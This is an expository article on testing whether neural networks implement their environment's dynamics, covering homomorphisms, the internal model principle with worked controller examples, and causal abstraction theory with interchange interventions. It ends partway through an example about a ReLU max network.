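# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a test of whether a neural network implements its environment's dynamics

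## World models, causal models and maps that preserve dynamics

In research on neural networks, a world model is a set of internal states that correspond to states of the network's environment. Some networks have one because engineers built in a simulator. In the disputed cases, engineers trained a network only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a taxi's next turn, and researchers later reported that its activations (the numbers its units take on while it processes an input) track the taxi's location. An older, related idea in control theory is the internal model principle, a family of results showing that, under stated assumptions, a successful regulator contains a model of what generates its disturbances.

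A network can "keep track" of its environment in at least three senses, which a robot on a grid can illustrate. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on 500,000 random programs. Each program steers a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with instructions such as "move", "turn left" and "turn right". Before each program, the training text showed five pairs of grids, each showing the grid before and after the program ran. The text never showed the grids in between, so any record the network has of the robot's position partway through a program was not copied from the text.

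Suppose the robot is in column 3 of row 5, facing east, and receives the instruction to move. The decoding claim is that a function of the network's activations returns "column 3, row 5, east". The use claim is that the network's prediction depends on the activations through that value, so that replacing the activations with those for a robot facing a wall changes the prediction as a wall would. The update claim is that the instruction to move takes every internal state that represents column 3, facing east with free floor ahead, to one that represents column 4, and that for every other state and instruction, the resulting internal state likewise represents the robot's actual next state.

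"World model" has a weak sense, which requires only the decoding claim, and a stronger sense, which also requires the update claim. The discussion below uses the stronger sense, but the weaker one is common, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) defined it precisely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They split a network into an early part, from input to activations, and a late part, from activations to output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps them to the same description that one would get by describing the world directly. The function must be simple because a complicated enough one could itself do the computation that one wants to credit to the network. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner has a camera, and the description is the robot's place on a floor plan. They left the effects of actions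 to later work.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, tested whether a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan encodes the taxi's position, uses it and updates it correctly. For 99.6% of intersections, their decoder recognised the taxi's presence there with at least 90% accuracy on new data. To test use, they edited the activations so that the encoded position became an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn then led to the destination in at least one scene. To test the update, they injected the code for an intersection, fed in a move, and looked at which intersection's code grew most afterwards. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6% of streets, and the correct neighbour was among the top five for 93.3%. The editing test required only one success per intersection,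 so the gap between 99.3% and 76.6% does not measure how much weaker the update is. But the update result could not have been derived from the other two.

### Homomorphisms of dynamical systems

A discrete dynamical system with inputs consists of a set of states, a set of inputs, and a rule F that gives the next state:

s′ = F(s, a).

For the robot, s is its position and heading, along with the fixed layout of the obstacles, a is an instruction, and F determines where the robot ends up. The network is a second system of the same kind, with activations x as its state and its own rule x′ = f(x, a). In a recurrent network, which passes a single vector from step to step, x is that vector. A transformer also uses its activations for earlier items in the sequence, so x has to include them; the activations for the latest item alone do not generally determine what comes next.

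The update claim now becomes an equation. A map h from network states to environment states is a homomorphism if, for every x and every a,

h(f(x, a)) = F(h(x), a).

The left side advances the network and then applies h, while the right side applies h and then advances the environment. We can draw this as a square with the network along the top edge, the environment along the bottom, and h running down both sides. From the top left corner, one can go right and then down, or down and then right. If both routes always end at the same environment state, the square commutes, and a diagram of maps with this property is called a commuting diagram.

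Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) state the condition more generally in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. Their maps translate inputs as well as states, which helps when the network receives a word and the robot a motor command. If both systems take the same inputs, a map on states is enough. When such a map also reaches every state of the simpler system, they call the simpler system a model of the detailed one and relate this to what other fields call coarse-graining. A robot with a few hundred combinations of position and heading is much simpler than a network with thousands of activations, so the network is the detailed system and the robot's dynamics are the coarse-graining.

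Two counters illustrate the equation. The detailed counter runs modulo 8, so its states are 0 to 7, the input a is 0 or 1, and f(x, a) is the remainder of x + a on division by 8. The simpler counter works the same way modulo 4, and h(x) is the remainder of x on division by 4. If the detailed counter is at 7 and the input is 1, it rolls over to 0, and h(0) = 0. Applying h first gives h(7) = 3, and the simpler counter then goes from 3 to 0. The two routes agree for every state and input, because rolling over subtracts 8, which is a multiple of 4 and so doesn't change the remainder on division by 4.

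Suppose h instead groups neighbours, sending 0 and 1 to group 0, 2 and 3 to group 1, and so on. This map also has four values, and anyone who can read the large counter can read the group without error. But adding 1 to state 0 gives 1, which is still in group 0, while adding 1 to state 1 gives 2, which is in group 1. The group therefore has no dynamics of its own, because no rule can determine the next group from the current group and the input. A map h has such a rule F exactly when states that h merges stay merged after every input.

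If the equation holds exactly, it also holds for sequences of inputs, because the squares can be set side by side. An approximate homomorphism may not stay accurate over a sequence, because small errors at each step may grow.

A decoder h can return the true state at every step of every recorded run even if the network never computes that state itself. When h is this accurate, h(x′) = s′ = F(s, a) = F(h(x), a), so the square commutes on those runs. This would also hold for a network that merely stored the list of past instructions, provided that h did the navigation by replaying the list from the robot's starting point. Appending an instruction and replaying the longer list gives the same position as replaying the shorter list and taking one more step. For the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues have evidence that it does not work this way. Erasing the traces of past positions from the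 activations made the current intersection harder to decode, whereas erasing the past moves did not, so the network seems to carry a running estimate forward instead of replaying the route. They had to change the activations to learn this, because recorded runs alone would not have shown it.

### Causal models and interventions

In the theory of causal models, such a change is an intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the variables in the model. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies every mechanism. If a model has finitely many variables and none of them depends on itself, even indirectly, it has exactly one solution. An intervention (the paper calls this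 kind "hard") replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

Observing an effect can support an inference about its cause, but intervening on the effect doesn't change the cause. The first example has two variables. X is a digit whose mechanism sets it to 0, and Y is true if X is greater than 5 and false otherwise. Without intervention, X is 0 and Y is false. Fixing X at 7 makes Y true. Fixing Y at true leaves X at 0, because X's mechanism doesn't depend on Y. Someone who only watched the model run with various settings of X could infer from a true Y that X was above 5, but they couldn't infer this if Y had been forced to be true.

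A neural network is a causal model. Its variables are the input, hidden and output units, and their values are the activations. In a standard feed-forward network, each hidden unit's mechanism computes a weighted sum of the units in the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The mechanisms of the input units are arbitrary constants, so presenting an input to the network is an intervention. Economists and meteorologists have to guess at the mechanisms they study, but researchers studying a neural network can, as Geiger and colleagues stress, measure and set every variable exactly. They know the network's full causal structure, but not whether a much smaller causal model that a person can follow describes it faithfully.

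A dynamical system can also be written as a causal model by giving each time step its own variables. The network becomes a chain of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, with an input at each step and f as the mechanism for every state after the first. The environment becomes a parallel chain with F in place of f. Intervening on x₁ puts the network into a state it did not reach by itself. One can then apply f and check whether x₂ decodes to the state given by F. The street test on the taxi network roughly followed this procedure, injecting an intersection, feeding in a move and observing what became active.

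### Information that a network never uses

Most evidence for world models began with probes, which are classifiers that researchers train to predict some property, such as the robot's heading, from activations. High accuracy on new data supports the claim that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not the claim that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

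Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k, and its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the correct sum, taken entirely from the middle unit. A probe would perfectly support the hypothesis that the network adds i and j first and then adds k, since i + j and k can both be read from the hidden units. An interchange intervention, which replaces an activation with its value on another input, shows that the hypothesis is wrong. On the input 1, 2, 3, the hidden units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. If the hypothesis were right, replacing the value of the i + j unit with 9, its value on the input 4, 5, 6, would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6 because that unit's output weight is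 0.

Trained networks show the same mismatch as this one, which was wired to make the point, and they show it in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count up to ten objects, which it did without error. In its final layers, probes could read the total count from the activations at an object's location with more than 90% accuracy, yet swapping those activations between images did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly at the same locations, but swapping activations there could change the prediction from one object to two, so a researcher using only probes would have picked the wrong layers.

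A probe can also recover a property that is irrelevant to the network's task. In one experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), the property was random noise, and probes still recovered it well above chance. There is a general reason to expect this in language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts give a standard transformer language model different final activations with probability one, both at random initialisation and after any finite amount of ordinary training. The robot's position is a function of its starting point and the instructions so far. If the prompt contains both, some function from activations to position must exist, whether or not the network has learned anything about grids.

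That function might be very complicated, so researchers prefer simple probes, but simplicity is not a complete safeguard. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on symbols from a process with four hidden states and used a linear probe to read off what an ideal observer would believe about the current state. When the symbols made the state fairly easy to infer, the probe's average error was 0.029 on the trained networks and 0.032 on untrained networks of the same design.

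Jin and Rinard recognized that their probe, rather than the network, might be computing the robot's position. Their linear probe scored 63% and a two-layer one 82%, a gap that could arise if the stronger probe did some of the interpreting itself. They therefore assigned different meanings to the instructions and trained new probes to predict the robot's state under those meanings. If the activations held only a transcript of the program, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones, but they did worse. This is good evidence for a demanding form of the decoding claim. However, the control changed the probe's task and not the network's activations, so it does not test whether the network's output depends on those activations.

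A successful intervention does not establish that a network updates its state as its environment does. In *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, Yang (2026) separates evidence that a network uses a state from evidence that it updates the state, since either can be found without the other. Yang found evidence of use but not of update in Qwen3-4B, a language model that read about containers being emptied and filled with colours. At layer 28 of 36, replacing activations shifted the model's answers towards the substituted state. Yang also fitted a linear map plus a constant shift to each action's effect on the activations, but applying two such maps in succession failed to reproduce the network's activations after two actions. More flexible maps, or other layers, might do better. However, an edit can also push activations to values that the network never produces on its own. In that case,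 the edit shows that the output computation can read a state inserted by hand, but not that the network gets from one state to the next as its environment does.

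## The commuting condition in the internal model principle

Control theorists asked whether a system that succeeds at regulation must contain an internal model, rather than opening up a system to look for one. Regulation means keeping some quantity at its target value despite disturbances. The plant is whatever the controller steers, and the error is the difference between the quantity and its target. The disturbances come from an exosystem, a dynamical system that runs by itself and that the controller cannot influence.

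In papers from 1975 and 1976, Francis and Wonham answered the question for linear systems. If a controller drives the error to zero in the long run, and still does so when the plant's parameters change somewhat, then it must use feedback of the regulated quantity and contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, quote the original requirement for "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals". "Reduplicated" means that the controller needs one copy for each error it has to cancel.

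### A constant disturbance and an integrator

Take a boat that has to hold its position in a current. Its position p is its distance in metres from the target, so p is also the error. Every minute the current moves the boat by d metres and the engine moves it by u metres:

p′ = p + d + u.

The current is constant, so the exosystem's rule is d′ = d. A controller that responds only to the present error might set u = −p. If d = 3, the boat settles 3 metres off target, because the engine's push cancels the current only at that distance. A stronger response, u = −kp, reduces the offset to 3/k, but from k = 2 upwards the boat overshoots and never settles, so when it does settle, the offset is always more than 1.5 metres.

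An integrator removes it. The controller now stores a number c, adds the error to it every minute, and uses it to set the engine:

c′ = c + p and u = −c − 2p.

If the boat starts on target with c = 0, the current first carries it 3 metres away. A minute later it is back on target with c = 3, and it stays there. From any other start, p = 0 and c = d after two minutes. Once p is 0, the controller's rule c′ = c + p becomes c′ = c, which has the same form as the current's rule d′ = d and is the copy that the theorem requires. *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) defines a regulator as having an internal model if it can generate all the required signals while the error is identically zero.

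The integrator copies the current's dynamics but does not measure the current. If the engine delivers only 80% of the thrust the controller orders, the boat still ends up on target, but c settles at 3.75 instead of 3. This is because c stores the effort needed to cancel the disturbance. Bin and colleagues also describe the internal model as a model of the control input that holds the error at zero. A designer who knew that d = 3 could leave out the integrator and set u = −3 − p, but that boat would settle off target if the current or the engine changed. The theorem therefore requires regulation that survives changes in the parameters.

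The copy a controller needs depends on the disturbance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that a sinusoidal disturbance requires an oscillator. For a disturbance that follows a polynomial of degree N, *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) gives a chain of N + 1 integrators as the simplest choice. If the current strengthens by half a metre per minute every minute, a single integrator leaves the boat permanently half a metre off target, and a second integrator is needed to remove the error. The copy does not have to include a model of the boat. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the necessary copy concerns only the exosystem, and a designer uses information about the plant to make the loop stable.

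### The definition of a model

Wonham's *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976) extended the result to abstract automata, and Hepburn and Wonham's *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds* (1984) extended it to smooth nonlinear systems. Baltieri and colleagues restate the Hepburn–Wonham version for plain sets and functions in discrete time, which makes it possible to see how much the result depends on each assumption.

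Their definition of a model adds a translation of inputs to the homomorphism equation. For a map from a system X with rule f to a system M with rule g, where μₛ translates states and μᵢ translates inputs, the equation becomes

μₛ(f(x, i)) = g(μₛ(x), μᵢ(x, i))

for every state x and input i of X. M is a model of X if both parts are also surjective: μₛ reaches every state of M and, from each x, μᵢ reaches every input of M. If neither system has inputs, the condition shrinks to μ(f(x)) = g(μ(x)).

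The translation of an input may depend on the system's state. Without this dependence, we could not compare a component with the whole that contains it. The current, the boat and the controller together form a closed system with state (d, p, c) and no inputs, while the controller alone has the boat's position as an input. We can read both c and the position p that the controller is about to receive from the whole state, and these two readings satisfy the equation. However, the controller is still not a model of the whole, because each whole state supplies only one value of p and the controller could receive many. Only a system without inputs can model a system without inputs, so a controller that still responds to its sensors does not qualify, and the proof has to remove its input.

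### What each assumption buys

The first assumption specifies how the parts of the system affect each other. The environment, which is Baltieri and colleagues' name for the exosystem, evolves independently of the plant and the controller. The plant's next state depends on the states of all three. The controller's next state depends on its own state and the plant's, which it can observe completely. This assumption alone gives only the projection from the whole system to the controller, (d, p, c) ↦ c.

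The second assumption is that regulation succeeds. A target set specifies which combinations of environment and plant states are acceptable; for the boat, these are all states with p = 0. The closed system must have an attracting set inside the target set. From any starting state, the system enters the attracting set after finitely many steps and never leaves it. Being in the target set is not enough, because a boat at p = 0 with c = 1 in a current of 3 is on target but will be 2 metres away a minute later. The attracting set consists of the states (d, 0, d), in which the controller has already built up the right correction. Restricting the projection to this set gives a map onto the controller states that occur during successful regulation. The part on states is therefore surjective by construction, but the controller still has an input.

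The third assumption is that, on the attracting set, the controller's next state depends only on its current state. Engineers call this open-loop operation, in contrast to closed-loop operation, where the controller responds to the plant. The assumption's name, "error feedback", makes sense if the error is the controller's only input, because on target the error is zero and the controller receives nothing from the plant to respond to. The boat satisfies the assumption, since c′ = c when p = 0.

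These three assumptions yield the first theorem: the controller, restricted to the states it occupies during successful regulation, is a model of the whole closed system of environment, plant and controller, restricted to that system's attracting set. The proof takes a few lines, because the second assumption supplies the set and the third makes the square commute. Baltieri and colleagues regard this as the stronger of their two theorems because it doesn't need the fourth assumption.

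Many working controllers violate the third assumption. Baltieri and colleagues' example is error feedback under noise, with a target that includes some margin. Suppose gusts of wind push the boat and any position within a metre of the target is acceptable. The controller then must keep correcting while the boat is inside the margin, and two acceptable states with the same c can lead to different values of c′. The assumption can also fail without noise. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 20 °C and off at 24 °C can keep a room acceptably warm indefinitely, but whether the heating stays on for another minute depends on the room's temperature.

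Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, derives the third assumption from robustness instead of postulating it. He requires regulation to stay perfect under a family of parameter changes broad enough that, for a given controller state, the environment and the plant can be in any of their states. If the controller's next state is the same in all these cases, that next state cannot depend on the environment or the plant. This resembles the linear theorem, in which robustness also forces the copy. But it replaces one strong assumption with another, and testing a controller in a single environment gives no evidence for either.

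The fourth assumption concerns the environment. Consider the environment states that occur somewhere in the attracting set. The assumption is that each of them occurs there exactly once, so that the state of the environment fixes the state of everything else. In technical terms, the attracting full system and the attracting environment are isomorphic. One can then go from an environment state to the only full state that contains it, and from there to the controller state. Call this composite map ν, the environment's rule F and the controller's rule on target g. The second theorem, which is the Hepburn–Wonham principle proper, is that the controller models the environment through ν:

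ν(F(s)) = g(ν(s)).

For the boat, ν sends a current of 3 to the stored number 3.

Baltieri and colleagues call this assumption strong and hard to motivate in practice. It requires that the initial states of the plant and the controller eventually have no effect. Wonham's image of an orchestra playing to an attentive but passive audience fits a stable linear system, where the effect of the initial state does die out. For nonlinear systems, Bin and colleagues allow one environment state to correspond to several steady states, and they obtain a function from environment to controller only when each environment state corresponds to a single steady state.

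The assumption fails if the boat has two engines, each with its own stored number. The first number, c₁, accumulates errors as before, while the second, c₂, keeps its starting value, and the engines together supply −(c₁ + c₂) − 2p. The boat still reaches its target within two minutes, now with c₁ + c₂ = d. Neither number changes while the boat is on target, so the third assumption holds and the first theorem applies. But in a current of 3, the numbers may end up as 3 and 0, or as 1 and 2, depending on where c₂ started. The current no longer determines the controller's state, so ν does not exist. Yet the controller's state does not seem to contain less information about the current than the first boat's did, since adding the two numbers gives the current.

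### The direction of the map and the states it covers

The two-engine boat shows why the direction of the map matters. The map h for neural networks goes from the network to the environment, whereas the control-theoretic map ν goes from the environment to the controller. In the square for ν, the environment is the detailed system on the top edge, and the controller is the coarse-graining below it. The boat has a map from controller to environment, the sum c₁ + c₂, that commutes with the dynamics, but no map ν exists in the other direction.

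The reverse can also happen. In the example of the boat with one engine, suppose the environment's state also includes whether it is day or night, which makes no difference to the current. The map ν still exists and commutes, and it sends "current of 3, day" and "current of 3, night" to the same stored number. The controller therefore counts as a model of this environment even though it doesn't record whether it is day or night.

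Wonham's version of the principle excludes such cases with a further condition, exosystem detectability, which requires that any two different states on the attracting set eventually produce different controller states. Combined with the third assumption, this makes the map one-to-one. Suppose two attracting states have the same controller state. On target, the controller's next state depends only on its present one, so the two controller states remain equal forever, and by detectability the two attracting states must be the same. The map can therefore be inverted on the controller states that occur, and the environment's state can be read from the controller's. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, suggests treating detectability as a rule for labelling states, under which two states count as one if the difference between them never affects the controller.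 That is reasonable for a theorem about regulation, but it means that the controller models only those distinctions in the environment that affect it. Baltieri and colleagues' definition doesn't include detectability, and a controller with a single state can satisfy that definition.

The map also has a limited domain, because both theorems cover only the attracting set, which contains states that the system reaches when regulation succeeds. Suppose the current jumps from 3 to 5. A minute later the boat is 2 metres off target with c still at 3, and after another minute it is back on target with c = 5. In between, the controller follows c′ = c + p, which is not the current's rule, and the theorems don't cover this behaviour. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* raises a similar problem in engineering terms, noting that the principle guarantees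 that the error converges but provides little information about how the error and the control input behave before then. For a neural network, the comparable set would contain the activations that arise while it predicts correctly, but the interventions used in causal abstraction can put the network into states outside that set.

### Who states the map

Nothing inside the boat computes ν. Baltieri and colleagues emphasise that a model in their sense is a map between two systems and exists outside both, in a designer's or control theorist's description of them. The theorems establish that the controller's behaviour must mirror the system's when regulation succeeds, but not that any mechanism in the controller represents the environment or makes predictions about it.

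The definition therefore admits cases that few people would call models. Baltieri and colleagues describe one class, which they call trivial models. Suppose a system consists of two parts that never affect each other, such as a boat and a wristwatch lying on a desk ashore. The projection onto the watch commutes with the dynamics and is surjective, so the watch is a model of the pair. But the watch's state carries no information about the boat. The case is trivial because the parts are uncoupled, not because the map is a projection. The map in the first theorem is also a projection, and there one can infer the current from the stored number.

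Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, takes the objection further. One of his counterexamples is a bicycle's suspension spring, with the terrain under the wheel as the environment and level riding as the target. If the terrain gradually flattens out, the spring meets all of Wonham's assumptions, and its length mirrors the height of the ground. But the ground sets that length at every moment, so the spring can't be run on its own to predict the terrain. The boat's integrator can run without input from its environment. If its sensor line is cut once the boat is on target, so that it receives a constant zero, it still outputs the right thrust command, whereas a spring without ground beneath it returns to its natural length. Requiring that the environment not physically influence the controller while the system is on target would exclude the spring and keep the integrator.

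Thobani's second counterexample, to that stricter requirement, is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, a low one drags it to the seabed, and no later wave moves it. The rock also contains a clock, a radioactive process that is never in the same state twice. The clock and the rock's location together determine the height of the current wave. If the rock's states are grouped by that height, the groups correspond one-to-one to wave heights and alternate exactly as the waves do. The problem, according to Thobani, is that nothing uses this correspondence, and that in general one could sort the rock's states into groups only by looking at the waves.

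This second complaint is weaker for alternating waves than Thobani makes it. If the clock's states came with a count, they could be grouped by location and whether the count is even, without anyone looking at the sea. The complaint is stronger when the environment's rule is complicated, because whoever groups the states then has to calculate the environment's course. The example also depends on first merging the rock's states to suit the waves, which Baltieri and colleagues' theorems do not allow because they take the controller's states as given. Thobani proposes that a genuine model must also make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour, which the commuting equation does not require.

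### Reading the map as belief

Baltieri and colleagues also use the map in reverse, going from a state of the model to the set of states that map to it. Suppose the two counters from earlier, one modulo 8 and one modulo 4, both advance by 1 at every step. When the small counter shows 3, the large one must be at 3 or 7, and an observer can treat the set {3, 7} as the small counter's belief about the large one. One step later the large counter is at 4 or 0, and {0, 4} is the set for the small counter's new state, 0. In other cases the advanced set may be only part of the set for the new state, and the belief then expands to the whole set because the model can't tell its members apart.

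Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model of a closed system can be read as a simple form of Bayesian filtering, the procedure for revising beliefs about a changing hidden state as observations come in. In this form, beliefs classify each hidden state as possible or impossible, without assigning probabilities. Observations never alter the belief, because the model has no inputs, and the beliefs that go with different states of the model never overlap. Bayesian filtering in general has none of these restrictions, so they consider it the broader notion of a model.

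In a follow-up, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use the broader notion to drop the third and fourth assumptions and the requirement that the controller observe the plant completely. They look for a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the system never leaves. An agent in a given state is interpreted as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set. After the agent has acted and received a sensor reading, its next belief must include every environment state that is still possible, though it may include others, which amounts to forgetting. They prove that an agent regulates successfully exactly when it can be interpreted this way, with beliefs that always imply that its goal is met. The thermostat, which failed the third assumption, can be interpreted this way.

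A doorstop also counts as having a belief under the theorem. It has only one state, and the belief attributed to it is always that the environment is somewhere in the acceptable set. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and locate the interesting differences between systems in how much the attributed beliefs change with what happens. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on the evidence at every step. Most of the systems that researchers care about lie between the doorstop and the detective, but the theorem does not determine where. The observer must also decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which of several suitable sets to use, and a different choice of set gives the same agent different beliefs.

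## Exact and constructive causal abstraction

The theorems about regulators describe undisturbed systems, but causal abstraction also covers disturbed ones. If a high-level model H faithfully simplifies a low-level model L, we should be able to use H to predict correctly what happens when someone changes L by hand. A summary of L can be accurate and still not let us predict the effects of such changes.

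Total cholesterol is such a summary. Some trials found that diets which raised it increased the risk of heart disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, trace the conflict to the fact that the total combines LDL, which raises the risk, with HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. Raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease, even though the total can be computed from its parts.

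### Exact transformations

An exact transformation from L to H consists of two maps. The map τ translates states: it takes an assignment of values to all of L's variables and returns an assignment to all of H's. The map ω translates interventions, taking an intervention I on L to an intervention ω(I) on H. Write Solve for the values that a model's variables take once it has run. In the deterministic form that Geiger and colleagues use, the condition is

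τ(Solve(L under I)) = Solve(H under ω(I))

for every intervention I that ω translates. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the resulting activations. On the right, one translates the intervention and runs the high-level model. This is a commuting square like the one for homomorphisms, except that its horizontal sides run a whole model under an intervention instead of advancing a state by one step. Rubenstein and colleagues stated the original condition for models with random inputs, so their two sides are probability distributions.

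The map ω must send at least one intervention on L to each intervention that H allows. Otherwise H's predictions would cover interventions that correspond to nothing that could be done to L. ω must also preserve the order of interventions, in which one comes before another if the second makes all the same settings and possibly more. For example, removing one light bulb comes before removing both.

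To show why order matters, Rubenstein and colleagues take a low-level model in which X₁ is always 1, X₂ is random, and a third variable depends on their sum. The high-level model keeps the sum, called Y, and the third variable. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, so ω can translate it as "set Y to 1". Setting both X₁ and X₂ to 0 makes the sum 0, so ω can translate that as "set Y to 0". All the distributions match under this ω. But in the low-level model the second intervention only adds a setting of X₁ to the first, while in the high-level model it contradicts the first. In another of their examples, X₁ and X₂ always cancel, and an ω that ignores order translates "do nothing" as "set Y to 0", so a user of the high-level model would think someone had intervened when nobody had.

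When the conditions hold, they can justify very coarse descriptions. Suppose many causes act linearly on many effects. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a model of the average cause and the average effect is an exact transformation if every cause has the same total influence on the effects, and if interventions act on all the causes together or all the effects together. Cholesterol violates the equal-influence condition because LDL and HDL have opposite effects.

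Another of their theorems, about linear processes that settle to a fixed value over time, bears more directly on world models. Its τ maps a process's whole history to that value. If x halves at every step and then gains a constant e, it settles at 2e, and the high-level model is x = 2e. That model correctly predicts the effect of holding variables fixed for the entire run, but it contains no steps. An exact transformation of a network can therefore leave out the network's dynamics, so testing a claim about transitions requires a high-level model that has transitions.

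### What each further requirement rules out

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations can also relate unrelated models. Suppose two deterministic models each have a single possible input, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, whatever the two compute, because τ can send every state of one model to the only solution of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a uniform transformation, which requires the equation to hold for every probability distribution over the low-level inputs. This amounts to checking the equation input by input.

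Uniform transformations are still too permissive, because they can relate models with different causal structures. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in model A, but ignores X₁ and has its own input in model B. The allowed interventions on A set X₁ to 0 or to 1, and those on B set both variables to 0 or both to 1. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω pair "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for 0. Paired interventions put the two models in the same state, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in A. Similarly, a researcher who always overwrote two groups of neurons together could not tell whether one group drives the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar case, in which the transformation stays exact after the high-level model loses a causal link.

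The problem arises because ω can be chosen freely. Since τ changes nothing here, "set X₁ to 1" should translate to itself. Beckers and Halpern's next definition, τ-abstraction, derives ω from τ. For a low-level intervention I, τ maps all the low-level states in which I's settings hold to a set of high-level states. If these are exactly the high-level states in which the settings of some intervention J hold, then ω(I) = J. If no such J exists, ω(I) is undefined.

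A referendum with 99 voters in three groups of 33 illustrates the rule. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, while the high-level model has only the number of yes votes in each group, the campaign's advertisements and the winner. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes the group's total, so it has a high-level counterpart. Fixing one voter's choice at yes has no counterpart, because the total could still be anything from 1 to 33, which is neither a single value nor the full range from 0 to 33.

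A τ-abstraction also requires that τ map at least one low-level state to each high-level state. Otherwise, one could add a switch to a faithful high-level model and have τ always set it to on. The enlarged model could then do anything with the switch off, because no low-level state would map to a state where that behavior could be checked.

A modeller can still allow only convenient interventions. Strong τ-abstraction prevents this by requiring that every high-level intervention have a low-level counterpart and that the equation hold for every low-level intervention τ can translate. Beckers and Halpern give examples that do not meet these requirements.

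In one example, the low-level variables are the pixels of a 100 by 100 black-and-white grid, and the high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels. If the upper half is entirely white, the left half can contain at most 2,500 black pixels, so the two counts cannot be set independently. In another example, the low-level variables are an object's mass, height and velocity, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, because height and velocity can still vary, so τ maps this intervention to no intervention on the energies. Yet changing the mass from 1 to 2 kilograms, at the same height and velocity, doubles both energies. The equation therefore fails unless the modeller forbids interventions on the mass alone. With that restriction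 the abstraction is no longer strong, but Beckers and Halpern still consider it sensible and useful.

Constructive abstraction also restricts which low-level variables τ can use to determine each high-level variable. The low-level variables must divide into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus possibly a leftover group that τ ignores. Each high-level variable must be a function of its own group alone. The referendum satisfies this condition, but the energies do not, since both depend on the mass. Models A and B do not satisfy it either, because a constructive abstraction is by definition also a strong one. When the condition holds, an experimenter can set a high-level variable by overwriting only its group.

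Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps given "a few minor technical conditions". *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not constructive. Beckers and Halpern did not specify the conditions, so it is unclear whether these examples refute the conjecture or only show that it needs such conditions.

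### Alignments and three ways to simplify

Geiger and colleagues adapt constructive abstraction to neural networks. They start with an alignment, which partitions the low-level variables into groups, as above, and maps the values of each group to the values of its high-level variable. The alignment determines τ, and it determines ω for interventions that fix whole groups. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction if it is an exact transformation of the low-level model under τ and ω.

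Beckers and Halpern require the value maps to cover every low-level value, whereas Geiger and colleagues allow partial maps. Partial maps suit networks, because activations can take far more values than a concept has. If an activation near 1 means "facing east" and one near 0 means "facing west", an activation of 17 may mean nothing. If an intervention that ω translates produces such a value, the equation fails. But interventions that ω does not translate are never tested, so a hypothesis can also pass because a partial map leaves out the interventions on which it would fail.

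Every alignment breaks down into three operations. Marginalization drops variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge turns each remaining group of variables into one variable whose value is the list of its members' values. Value merge then treats some of those values as the same. In an example Geiger and colleagues take from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird pecks at anything red, so an explanation of its pecking can merge crimson with scarlet.

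The operations always produce an alignment, but there may be no high-level model that fits it. In an example from Geiger and colleagues' preprint, X is 0 or 1 and Y = X + 2. If a value merge combines both values of X into one, the merged value doesn't determine whether Y is 2 or 3. The counter whose neighbouring states were grouped together also failed because its merged states had different effects.

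Geiger and colleagues illustrate the operations with a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, X₁ and X₂. Its hidden units use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

Y₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂), Y₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁), Y₃ = ReLU(X₁ + X₂).

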